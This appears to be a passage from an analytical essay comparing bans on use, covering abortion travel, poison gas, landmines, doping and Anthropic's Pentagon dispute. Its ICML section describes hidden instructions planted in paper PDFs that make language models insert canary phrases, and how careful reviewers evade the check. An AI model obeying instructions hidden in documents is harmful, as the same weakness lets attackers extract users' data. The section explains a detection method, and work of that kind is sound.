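In June 2022 the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, and 14 states then banned it almost entirely, according to *Impact of Dobbs v. Jackson on Abortion Access in Colorado*. The bans are relevant here only as a measure of how distance changes a ban's effect. Residents of these states can still travel to a clinic in a state without a ban, and the length of the trip varies widely.

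Economists had measured the effect of distance before 2022, using a Texas law that closed nearly half of the state's abortion clinics in late 2013. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Lindo, Myers and colleagues (2020) compared counties where the distance to a clinic rose a lot with counties where it rose little. For women who had lived closest to a clinic, an extra 25 miles reduced abortions by about 10%. Extra distance had a significant effect only on women who had started within 200 miles of a clinic. Someone who already faces a trip of several hundred miles probably needs a day off work and somewhere to stay, and another 25 miles adds little to that.

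*Projected Health Outcomes Associated With 3 US Supreme Court Decisions in 2022* projects that longer drives after the Dobbs ruling would lead to 30,440 fewer abortions a year in the 13 states that had bans in March 2023. The figure would rise to 76,612 if other states considered likely to ban abortion did so. Some of that increase would come from the new states' own residents, but a new ban can also make bans in neighboring states more effective by closing clinics that residents of those neighboring states had been driving to.

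The Guttmacher Institute, a research group that supports abortion rights, estimated that about 170,000 people crossed a state line for an abortion in 2023, roughly twice as many as in 2020. About 35,000 of them came from Texas. Counts like these miss people who obtained pills informally, so they can't show how many abortions the bans prevented.

Births are a better measure of the net effect, because they reflect every way around a ban, including those nobody reports. *The Effects of Post-Dobbs Abortion Bans on Fertility* (Dench, Pineda-Torres and Myers, 2024) compared states with bans to states where abortion remained legal, using a method related to synthetic control. In the first half of 2023, births in the states with bans were 2.3% higher than they would otherwise have been, or about 32,000 extra births a year. The increase was larger in Texas (5.1%) and Mississippi (4.4%), where the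 distance to a clinic had grown most. *US Abortion Bans and Fertility* (Bell and colleagues, 2025) used a different method and a slightly different set of states, and put the increase at 1.7% through the end of 2023.

The 32,000 extra births are close to the 30,440 fewer abortions in the projection. The match is partly luck, because some pregnancies end in miscarriage and the projection counts only the effect of driving distance. But it supports the view that distance explains much of the bans' first-year effect. Births can also change for unrelated reasons, such as migration, and a 2% estimate is small enough for such changes to affect it noticeably.

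### Abortion pills by mail

Patients who get abortion pills by mail don't have to drive to a clinic. Several states have passed shield laws, which protect their doctors from prosecution or lawsuits when they prescribe the pills online to patients in states with bans. #WeCount, a survey of providers by the Society of Family Planning, found that online prescriptions accounted for about 5% of US abortions in spring 2022 and about 25% by the end of 2024. By then, doctors working under shield laws provided roughly half of the abortions prescribed online.

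Prescribing under these laws began on a large scale only in mid-2023. Births in the first half of that year therefore reflect a period when most people had to travel or find pills informally. If mailed pills reach enough of the people who don't make the trip, later births should show a smaller effect, and the difference between Texas and states closer to legal clinics should narrow. The studies described here end too early to test this.

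States with abortion bans can respond by making remote supply riskier. In January 2025 a Louisiana grand jury indicted a New York doctor for allegedly prescribing abortion pills to a Louisiana resident. New York's governor refused to extradite the doctor. Louisiana's law still binds anyone who enters the state, but a doctor who stays in New York can keep prescribing.

### Paying once or paying every time

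The three cases differ in how much time, effort or money the substitute required, and how often. Switching to XVideos required almost none. Installing a VPN took some effort, and sometimes a paid subscription, but each use after that required almost nothing more. A trip to a distant clinic takes time and money every time, and the person may also have to arrange childcare or explain an absence from work.

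A ban should therefore lose force quickly when the substitute takes extra money or effort only once. The return of VPN searches in Italy to normal within days fits this pattern, though the evidence on programmers' output is mixed. A burden that recurs with every use should keep deterring people until somebody finds an easier way to supply the same thing, as doctors did when they began to mail pills.

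Police use of facial recognition fits the same pattern. Austin's detectives had to email Leander for every search, while New Orleans officers only had to download Project NOLA's app once. A study that measured displacement in the first months of the New Orleans ban, when officers still had to send requests to the state, would have missed Project NOLA, the supplier that mattered most.

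## Have bans on use ever held without control of supply?

At least one ban on use, the ban on poison gas, has held without control of supply. In the Second World War, Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union all had poison gas, and no treaty stopped them from making it, but none of them used it against another on the battlefield to any significant extent. The ban did not stop Italy from using gas against Ethiopians in the 1930s or Iraq from using it against Iranians in the 1980s.

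The difference depends partly on whether others can see a violation, whether the victims can retaliate, how useful the forbidden thing is, and who enforces the rule. These factors also help explain the mixed results of bans on landmines, doping in sport and AI-written peer reviews.

### The Geneva Protocol

The ban on gas began as a proposal to control supply. At a 1925 conference in Geneva on the arms trade, the United States wanted to prohibit exports of gases for use in war, according to *Primary Documents*. France instead suggested a protocol against using them, and Poland had bacteriological weapons added. Countries without a chemical industry had reason to prefer the French proposal, since an export ban would have left them without gas while their industrial neighbours kept making it.

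The Geneva Protocol, which took effect in February 1928, banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but did not limit acquiring or stockpiling them (Zanders, 2026, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*). Britain reserved the right to ignore the Protocol if its enemies did, and several other powers made similar reservations. In practice, these powers had promised only not to use gas first, so they had a reason to keep stocks for retaliation. The United States and Japan did not ratify the Protocol before the Second World War.

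### Why the main powers held back

An army could not have used gas secretly for long, because its victims would have had blistered skin and damaged lungs. The victims' governments could have retaliated with gas of their own. In 1942 Winston Churchill warned that if Germany used gas on the Soviet Union, Britain would use it on German cities. Franklin Roosevelt made a similar threat in 1943. The United States shipped mustard gas to Italy so that it could retaliate quickly. German bombers hit the ship in Bari harbour that December, and the leaking gas killed dozens of people.

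Germany had a nerve agent that the Allies lacked, tabun, which was far deadlier than mustard gas. But German experts wrongly suspected that the Allies had nerve agents too. By 1944 Allied bombers could also reach German cities much more easily than German bombers could reach Allied ones.

Gas had also become less useful. Soldiers carried masks, armies moved faster than in the trenches of the First World War, and contaminated ground slowed the attacker as well as the defender. In July 1944, Churchill asked his military chiefs to study a gas attack on Germany and dismissed moral objections as absurd. The chiefs advised against it, partly because they doubted that gas would be decisive and partly because they expected Germany to retaliate.

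This restraint protected only people whose side could retaliate with gas. Germany murdered Jews and other prisoners with gas in its death camps. Japan used gas repeatedly in China, which had no gas to use in return.

### Ethiopia and Iran

Italy and Ethiopia both belonged to the Protocol when Italian aircraft began to attack Ethiopians with mustard gas in December 1935. Foreign Red Cross doctors treated the victims, and Emperor Haile Selassie described their injuries to the League of Nations in June 1936. Ethiopia had no gas and almost no air force, and its soldiers had little protection, which made gas more useful against them than against a European army. That left enforcement to the League, which had imposed economic sanctions on Italy over the invasion. The sanctions did not include oil, and the League lifted them within weeks of the emperor's speech.

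Iraq, another party to the Protocol, used mustard gas and later nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s. United Nations investigators confirmed this in March 1984. The Security Council condemned the attacks but did not punish Iraq, partly because several powerful governments did not want Iran to win the war. Gas helped Iraq break up attacks by larger Iranian forces, and Iran had little or no gas to use in response. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja and killed thousands of civilians.

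Visibility made little difference in either war, because the governments that saw the violations were unwilling to do much about them.

### Deterrence or taboo?

Deterrence fits this pattern, since countries used gas when the victim could not reply and held back when it could, but the political scientist Richard Price argues in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that it is not enough to explain it. Both sides could also retaliate against the bombing of cities, and they bombed each other's cities anyway. Price thinks decades of condemnation had set gas apart from other weapons. Many officers disliked it and prepared for it half-heartedly, and an army without the training and shells for gas warfare is unlikely to start it.

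The war in the Pacific gives some support to his view. American forces did not use gas against the Japanese soldiers in the caves of Iwo Jima, although it suited the terrain and Japan could barely have retaliated. But until Germany surrendered in May 1945, using gas in the Pacific might have provoked its use in Europe. Deterrence was therefore weak only for the last three months of the war, and American planners spent part of that time considering gas for an invasion of Japan.

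Ethiopia looks like a problem for Price, because a taboo should protect the weak as well as the strong. He replies that Europeans did not apply the taboo equally. The Protocol's preamble, reproduced in NTI's *1925 Geneva Protocol Text*, says that gas had been "justly condemned by the general opinion of the civilized world", and many Europeans did not count Ethiopia as part of that world. This is plausible, but it means the taboo protected much the same countries as deterrence did, so it is hard to use these wars to tell the two explanations apart.

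Deterrence seems to explain who was attacked with gas better than the taboo against using it does. But the taboo better explains why governments singled out gas, and why they responded to the Geneva Protocol's failures by strengthening the ban instead of dropping it.

### From a ban on use to control of supply

Iraq had built its chemical weapons partly with ordinary industrial chemicals and equipment from foreign companies, many of them Western. One of the chemicals, thiodiglycol, is used to make both mustard gas and ballpoint pen ink. After the UN's findings, Australia invited other exporting countries to a meeting in 1985 to coordinate export licensing. This became the Australia Group, which now has more than 40 members. It has no treaty, and each member enforces a common list of controlled exports through its own laws. The controls came too late to stop Iraq, which kept using gas until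 1988.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and transfer of chemical weapons as well as their use. Members must destroy their stocks and let international inspectors visit chemical plants, and they may not sell certain chemicals to countries outside the Convention. By July 2023 they had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. Zanders credits the Geneva Protocol with laying the foundations for this by making chemical warfare illegitimate long before states agreed to give up the weapons.

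The Convention still depends partly on a use restriction. It defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, so people may use chlorine to treat water but not to kill. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up the stockpile it had declared, but international investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped chlorine on several towns. They also found that Syria had used sarin, a nerve agent with no comparable civilian use, so it had probably kept or made some in secret. Inspectors can look for hidden sarin, but they cannot take away a country's chlorine because it has legitimate uses.

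### Landmines and the neighbour outside the treaty

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, or Ottawa treaty, covered supply from the start. It bans the production, storage and transfer of anti-personnel mines as well as their use (Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). But it binds only its members. Russia is not a member, and neither are the United States, China, India and Israel, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL).

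Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. The treaty has no inspectorate and relies mainly on governments' own reports and on campaign groups that publicise violations. Minefields are hard to hide for long because they injure people for decades, though it can be difficult to prove who laid them. The threat of retaliation adds little restraint, because a country that fears invasion wants mines for its own defence whether or not the other side lays any.

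Five members have now left. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, and their withdrawal took effect six months later, according to the mine clearance charity MAG. Finland followed on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Abramson describes this as the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

To explain why their countries should leave the Ottawa Treaty, the Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (March 2025) says that military threats to the NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had "significantly increased" and that the four countries' forces needed the freedom to use new weapons. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, pointed out that Russia had never joined the treaty and used mines ruthlessly. Defense Magazine's *The Baltics Exit the Ottawa Treaty* argues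 that the war in Ukraine changed how these countries judged the risks of "unilateral disarmament".

Russia's absence from the treaty can't fully explain the withdrawals, because Russia was already outside it when all five countries joined. The risk of invasion later grew, which made mines more valuable. Baltic ministers called them an effective and relatively inexpensive way to delay enemy infantry, according to Militarnyi's *Baltic Defense Ministers Support Their Countries’ Withdrawal from Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Treaty*. A country can stay in a treaty for years without its rival if it doesn't expect to need the banned weapon.

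The Ottawa Treaty's exit clause also gives members that fear war a reason to leave before one starts. If a country is at war when its six months' notice ends, it stays bound until the war is over. Ukraine, which is still a member, says it has "suspended" the treaty while it is at war. *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (Global Rift, 2026) reports that Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow suspension.

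Poland and Finland, which have withdrawn from the Ottawa Convention, plan to produce millions of anti-personnel mines, as Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reported in November. Lithuania and Finland intended to supply Ukraine as well as themselves, according to LRT's *Lithuania formally withdraws from Ottawa Convention* (2025). If those plans go ahead, former members will be supplying mines to Ukraine, which the treaty still forbids to acquire them.

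Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). The five withdrawals cannot have caused this, because the first three took effect in the last week of 2025. Any harm from them will probably come later, if the countries lay mines and civilians return to the land.

### Testing athletes instead of suppliers

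Many substances banned in sport are ordinary medicines. Erythropoietin (EPO), for instance, treats anaemia and also improves endurance. Sports bodies cannot stop companies from making it, so they mainly test athletes. Their rules also punish trafficking, but they have little power over dealers outside sport. An athlete who fails a test can lose medals and face a ban of several years. The penalty takes away what the rule-breaker hoped to gain, as a court does when it excludes illegally obtained evidence.

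Doping is valuable to an athlete and hard for others to detect. Its victims are the rivals who compete clean, and they can't protect themselves by retaliating, because doping too would only spread the practice.

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) sets the rules on doping in sport. Laboratories analysed 288,865 samples in 2023 and found evidence of a banned substance or method in 0.80% of them, according to Athletics Africa's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report*. A rate that low could mean that few athletes dope or that the tests miss most of those who do.

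### How many athletes dope?

*Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (Ulrich, Pope and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 2,167 athletes at two events in 2011, the World Championships in Athletics in South Korea and the Pan-Arab Games in Qatar. The survey method let athletes admit to doping without revealing it to the interviewer.

Each athlete thought of someone whose birthday they knew. If the birthday fell between the 1st and the 10th of a month, the athlete answered whether that person was born in the first half of the year. If it fell later in the month, the athlete answered whether they themselves had knowingly doped in the past 12 months. The researchers saw only a "yes" or "no" and did not know which question it answered.

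They could still estimate the total. About a third of athletes should get the harmless question, and about half of those should say yes. Suppose that 458 out of 1,000 athletes say yes:

- About 333 answered the birthday question, and about 167 of them said yes.
- That leaves 291 yeses from the 667 who answered the doping question.
- The estimated doping rate is therefore 291/667, or 43.6%.

This was the estimate for the World Championships, and the estimate for the Pan-Arab Games was 57.1%. The researchers then tested how much different kinds of wrong answers could have inflated the results, for example by leaving out the athletes who answered fastest and might not have read the questions. They concluded that at least 30% of athletes at the World Championships and 45% at the Pan-Arab Games had doped. Only 0.5% and 3.6% of drug tests at the same events were positive, according to the University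 of Tübingen's *Doping study* (2017).

The two measures cover different periods, since a test finds only what is still in the body that day, while the survey asked about a whole year. An athlete could have used a drug in training and stopped in time to pass the test, but from the athlete's point of view, that is still a successful way around the ban.

Andrea Petróczi, one of the researchers on the 2018 study, has since questioned its figures. *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) uses a second survey from the same two events. Athletes read five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping, and reported only how many were true. On average, two of the birthday statements should be true, so any excess over two would come from athletes who had doped. The averages were below two, which would imply that fewer than zero athletes had doped. Petróczi and colleagues therefore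 assumed that some athletes had ignored the instructions and picked a low number. With that correction, they estimated doping at 21.2% for the World Championships and 10.6% for the Pan-Arab Games.

The correction looks doubtful because, when applied to a question about vitamins and other dietary supplements, it implied that 8.6% of athletes used them, whereas other research puts the figure at around 70%. Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, suggest that many athletes lost count because they had to add up the true statements in their heads. On that assumption, the same answers imply doping rates of at least 36.7% and 39.9%. This model fits the World Championships data less well than Petróczi's and the other data better, so fit alone doesn't show which model is right. The supplements result is a better reason to favour the higher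 estimates.

Careless answers are a weaker objection than they might seem. An athlete who taps at random says yes half the time, which pulls the 2018 method's estimate towards 50%. Nearly four-fifths of the athletes would have had to answer at random to turn a true rate of 20% into an estimate of 43.6%. Random answers also can't push an estimate above 50%, so they don't explain the Pan-Arab figure. Other mistakes, such as misreading which question to answer, could still have inflated both estimates.

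Doping may be less common outside elite athletics. *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models* (Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues, 2026) pooled 34 studies that used indirect questions like these. It estimated that 14.1% of competitive athletes in surveys covering several sports had doped in the past year. Many of those athletes competed well below world championship level.

Even the lowest estimate of doping at the 2011 World Championships is more than 40 times the share of positive tests there, so testing alone clearly did not produce high compliance. It may still have prevented a good deal of doping or forced athletes to use smaller doses, but nobody has surveyed a comparable championship without tests. WADA's president, Witold Bańka, said in November 2026 that sport can never fully eliminate doping (Carveth, 2026, *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist*). WADA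 also has a funding problem because the US government has not paid $11.4 million in dues.

### Reviewers who promised not to use AI

Scientific conferences rely on volunteer researchers to review submitted papers. Language models can write a plausible review in seconds, and conferences cannot control who makes or sells these models. The organisers of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) therefore asked some reviewers to promise not to use language models, then checked whether they had kept that promise.

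ICML had two policies on reviewers' use of language models. Policy A banned it, while Policy B let reviewers use the models to understand a paper and polish their writing. The organisers assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either. But authors who wanted their own papers reviewed without AI had to be willing to review under Policy A too, according to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*. Some reviewers may have agreed to Policy A mainly for that reason.

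*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains how the organisers caught reviewers who broke the ban. They drew up a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper. In the paper's PDF, they then added an instruction, hidden from human readers, that told any language model to include both phrases in its review. A reviewer who gave the PDF to a chatbot and pasted its answer into the review form would probably submit both phrases without noticing.

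The chance of picking any particular pair was less than one in ten billion, so an honest reviewer was very unlikely to use both by accident. The organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review at 0.0001. A person also checked every flagged review in case the reviewer had found the hidden text and was only mentioning it.

The check caught 506 reviewers, who had used language models in 795 reviews. ICML deleted those reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had broken the promise in more than half of their reviews. Each paper submitted to ICML must have a "reciprocal reviewer", normally one of its authors, who reviews other people's papers in return. ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, without considering their merits because their reciprocal reviewers had broken the promise.

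This penalty is much heavier than any known for the police officers who got round facial recognition bans. ICML could impose it quickly because it controlled something the reviewers wanted. The penalty also fell on co-authors who had done nothing wrong, which seems harsh, though it gives research teams a reason to watch their own members. The other 108 reviewers ICML caught were not reciprocal reviewers for papers still under consideration. They lost their reviews and perhaps their place as reviewers, but no paper.

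### Whom the hidden phrases missed

The 795 reviews were about 1% of all ICML reviews. But that total includes reviews under Policy B, so the share of Policy A reviews that broke the rule must have been higher. If half of all reviews came under Policy A, for example, the share would be about 2%.

The check also missed some careless users. In the organisers' experiments, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. If the rate during reviewing was 80%, about 200 more reviewers' texts came straight from a chatbot but lacked the two phrases.

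More careful reviewers could easily avoid detection. The method became public early in the review period, so a reviewer could find and remove the hidden text, or delete the odd phrases from the answer. A reviewer could also ask a model for a paper's weaknesses and write them up in their own words. Agarwal and colleagues accept that they may have caught only the "most egregious and careless" violations. The organisers cannot count the rest because they could not see the logs of the AI services that reviewers used.

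The method may also stop working, because it depends on models obeying instructions hidden in a document. AI developers are trying to remove this security weakness, which hackers can also use to make a model leak its user's data. As developers fix it, fewer models will insert the phrases, and the number of reviewers caught could fall even if just as many break their promise.

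## What changes when one AI company refuses a use and another accepts it?

When a technology company refuses to supply the police or the military, a rival usually takes the work. That happened after Google left a Pentagon drone project in 2018. It happened again in 2026. Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours.

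Anthropic's refusal still had some effects. The department took about seven months to replace Claude, and OpenAI's contract probably set tighter limits on surveillance than it otherwise would have. But there is no public evidence that the refusal prevented either use.

### Google, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Defense Department programme to find objects in drone footage automatically. Google supplied some of the software. After about 4,000 of its employees signed a letter of protest, the company told staff in June 2018 that it would not renew the contract, which ran out the following year. Palantir, a data analysis company, took over much of the work. Maven has since grown into a system that combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to help find targets, and in 2024 Palantir won a contract for it worth up to $480 million.

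Google's own refusal did not last. After the protest, it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, but it dropped that pledge in February 2025 and signed a new Pentagon contract five months later.

In June 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's murder, three large companies stopped offering face recognition to US police. IBM gave up general-purpose face recognition. Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of its software, which it later extended indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell to police departments until Congress regulated the technology, which Congress has not done.

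The pauses probably did little to reduce police use of facial recognition, because none of the three companies was a major supplier. Microsoft said it had not been selling to US police. Police could still buy from specialists such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview. Clearview's chief executive told the BBC in 2023 that the company had run nearly a million searches for US police.

### The two uses Anthropic excluded

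US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, partly through Palantir's Maven system. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI got deals of the same size that month, according to contracts Biddle obtained for *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). So the department already had three other suppliers when the dispute began.

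Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for many purposes, including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use.

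In autumn 2025 the defence department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law was not written to address the forms of surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough to fight without human control. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every AI contract include the "any lawful use" wording.

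When the two sides met on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department "had many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept.

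On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

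### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had based the designation on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. The first law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August.

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment, and that the company did not fit the law's definition of a risk. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that the company could not access a model once the department had installed it. Lin also noted that Hegseth had considered using the Defense Production Act days earlier, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security.

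The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. In April it refused to pause the designation. Weighing the harm to each side, it described Anthropic's as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", MeriTalk reported. On 25 September it upheld the designation, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

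The judges split two to one over whether a supply chain risk requires bad intent. The law's definition includes actions that "manipulate" a system in order to "deny" its operation. The majority read "deny" as declining to allow something, so it looked at "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, argued that Congress meant deceptive sabotage, and that the majority's reading would cover any contractor willing and able to enforce limits the department considers unreasonable. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology industry association, supports Henderson's view. Her concern seems fair, since software licences often restrict what a customer may do.

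On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because since 2018 it has reversed several panels that sided with the executive. No decision was known by early December, so the department could still exclude Claude under the second law.

### What OpenAI agreed to

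OpenAI published part of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The department may use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", the wording that Anthropic had rejected. But OpenAI also says it has three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two are close to Anthropic's.

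The contract's wording on weapons is weaker than that red line. It forbids OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Where none of these requires human control, the clause does not forbid the use. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen the limits. The published text supports this for one Pentagon directive, which it cites by date, but the clause on human control has no date.

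The surveillance terms in OpenAI's contract with the department changed within days. The first version barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with existing law. On 2 March, after criticism, the two parties added a ban on the models being "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The ban covers tracking people with data bought from brokers. US agencies maintain they can buy such data without a warrant, so the contract is stricter on this point than the law as the government reads it. The department also said that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

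The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still allow surveillance that the department can describe as incidental. Tech Policy Press asked what counts as mass domestic surveillance under the contract and which forms of it OpenAI thinks are currently legal.

OpenAI argues that its limits are easier to enforce than Anthropic's were. Its models run only in the cloud, behind safety software that OpenAI controls, and OpenAI staff with security clearances work alongside the department. If the arrangement works as described, OpenAI has a better chance of noticing a violation than Anthropic had. Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo, though he later apologised for the memo.

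Less is known about the terms that the other rivals, Google and xAI, accepted. Of the contracts for classified work, the Pentagon had released only OpenAI's by September, so Biddle could not compare its terms with theirs.

### How quickly did the department replace Claude?

The Pentagon found a willing supplier within hours, but removing Claude took much longer. In mid-March its chief AI officer said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products then used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Michael said the department had completed about two-thirds of the move by June. MeriTalk reports that he named OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini among the replacements on classified networks.

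On 10 September, Michael put the figure at about 90% of classified work (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department stopped using Claude altogether around the start of October, according to a BBC report carried by Prensa Libre (2026, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*). That was about a month after the 180-day deadline it had set itself in March.

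Officials may have made the move sound easier than it was. Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". But several people told the BBC that the military kept using Claude until early October, including for operations against Iran, according to a Taiwanese summary, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026). Both accounts can be true only if those operations used Claude outside Maven. A former defence official told the BBC that removing such a deeply integrated model would be painful.

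Belfiore (2026), in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, reported that Palantir's technology chief says the switch did not hamper operations. Palantir runs Maven and has an interest in saying so. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than both. Nobody has published test results or the cost of the move.

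These figures show how fast the department moved its ordinary work, such as intelligence analysis, which Anthropic had been willing to support. They don't measure the two uses Anthropic refused, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and it isn't known whether the department has used any company's model for either. OpenAI says the department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and was not planning it. If so, the dispute over surveillance concerned a use that neither Anthropic nor the department expected soon.

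### Who should set the limits?

The department argues that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military fights, and that a supplier with its own list of forbidden uses has a veto over operations. Michael said Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that the department could phone the company for permission to make an exception to one of the two limits. A commander could hardly wait for that permission during an attack. Thayer (2026), writing for a conservative think tank in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, says Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates when a model is essential to a mission.

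The argument gives the department a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a much weaker reason to stop every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic. Lin accepted that the department was free to switch, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do so. According to Huamani (2026), in *Judge*, government lawyers also argued that AI models are too vast and opaque for the department to check as it would check hardware. That may be true, but it applies equally to the models that replaced Claude.

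In March, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026) agreed that a company should not set the limits on government surveillance, but said that Congress and the courts should. Amodei has similarly said, "I actually do believe it is Congress's job." His example was the government buying data on Americans in bulk and analysing it with AI, which he thinks the law has not caught up with. After the August ruling, EFF (2026) welcomed Anthropic's victory but complained that Congress had left people's privacy to "the whims of private companies".

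EFF's argument is stronger. The department's position works only if existing law forbids the uses people fear, and the disagreement over purchased data suggests that it doesn't. A statute would also be much harder to get around by changing suppliers, since a law against mass surveillance would bind the department whichever model it used. Anthropic's limits applied only while the department used Claude. But Congress has been slow to act, and until it does, contracts may be the only limits on some lawful uses.

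### "If I don't supply it, someone else will"

A company that accepts a disputed contract can argue that refusing would change nothing. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examines this excuse in his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, using the example of a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if nobody did the work, but says someone else will do it if he refuses.

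Glover distinguishes the scientist's excuse, that someone else would do the job, from the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. Against the second excuse, he imagines 100 bandits who raid a village at lunchtime. Each takes one bean from each of 100 bowls, so no bandit makes a noticeable difference to anyone's lunch, but together they take all the food. Glover would hold each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the harm. This answer doesn't work against the scientist, because a replacement would do his whole job.

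One reply is that people should refuse to do wrong themselves, whatever others do. Glover discusses a line from the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. Anthropic made a similar argument when it told the court that dropping its limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Glover is wary of making such refusal an absolute rule, because it can put a person's own virtue ahead of what happens to the victims.

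In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams described a case in which refusing a job could make things worse. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job researching them. If he turns it down, it will go to a rival who will pursue the research more enthusiastically.

The benefit of a refusal can depend on how much harm the replacement does. Suppose a use would do the same amount of harm every month for five years, and one company's refusal delays it by seven months. The refusal prevents 7 of 60 months of harm, or about 12%. If the replacement does 13% more harm per month, because it has weaker safeguards or makes more mistakes, that benefit disappears.

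Derek Parfit argues in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act that makes no difference by itself may still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. The excuse that others would supply a capability anyway can therefore fail even if it is true. Four companies had Pentagon agreements in 2025, and each could have said that the other three would supply whatever it refused. If that excused each of them, nobody would be responsible for a harm that the four could have prevented together. This is a good argument about blame, but it doesn't help a company predict what its refusal will achieve when the others will accept.

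### What did Anthropic's refusal achieve?

A refusal can still matter if it delays the use, raises its cost, informs the public or changes what rivals accept. The evidence from the Anthropic dispute differs for each of these effects.

The clearest delay was in replacing Claude, because the military had built it deeply into its systems. A company that refuses before its product is in use would cause less delay, because the customer has nothing to remove. The delay did not interrupt the military's ordinary work, since the department kept using Claude while it switched. The delay may have postponed the excluded uses on networks where Claude was the only advanced model, but only if the department wanted those uses and was obeying the contract.

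The move also took up staff time, at the least. Michael concedes that relying on a single model had been a mistake, and the department now uses several, so the next refusal will disrupt it less. The dispute may therefore have made it harder for any one supplier to hold up the military, including a supplier with a better reason than Anthropic's.

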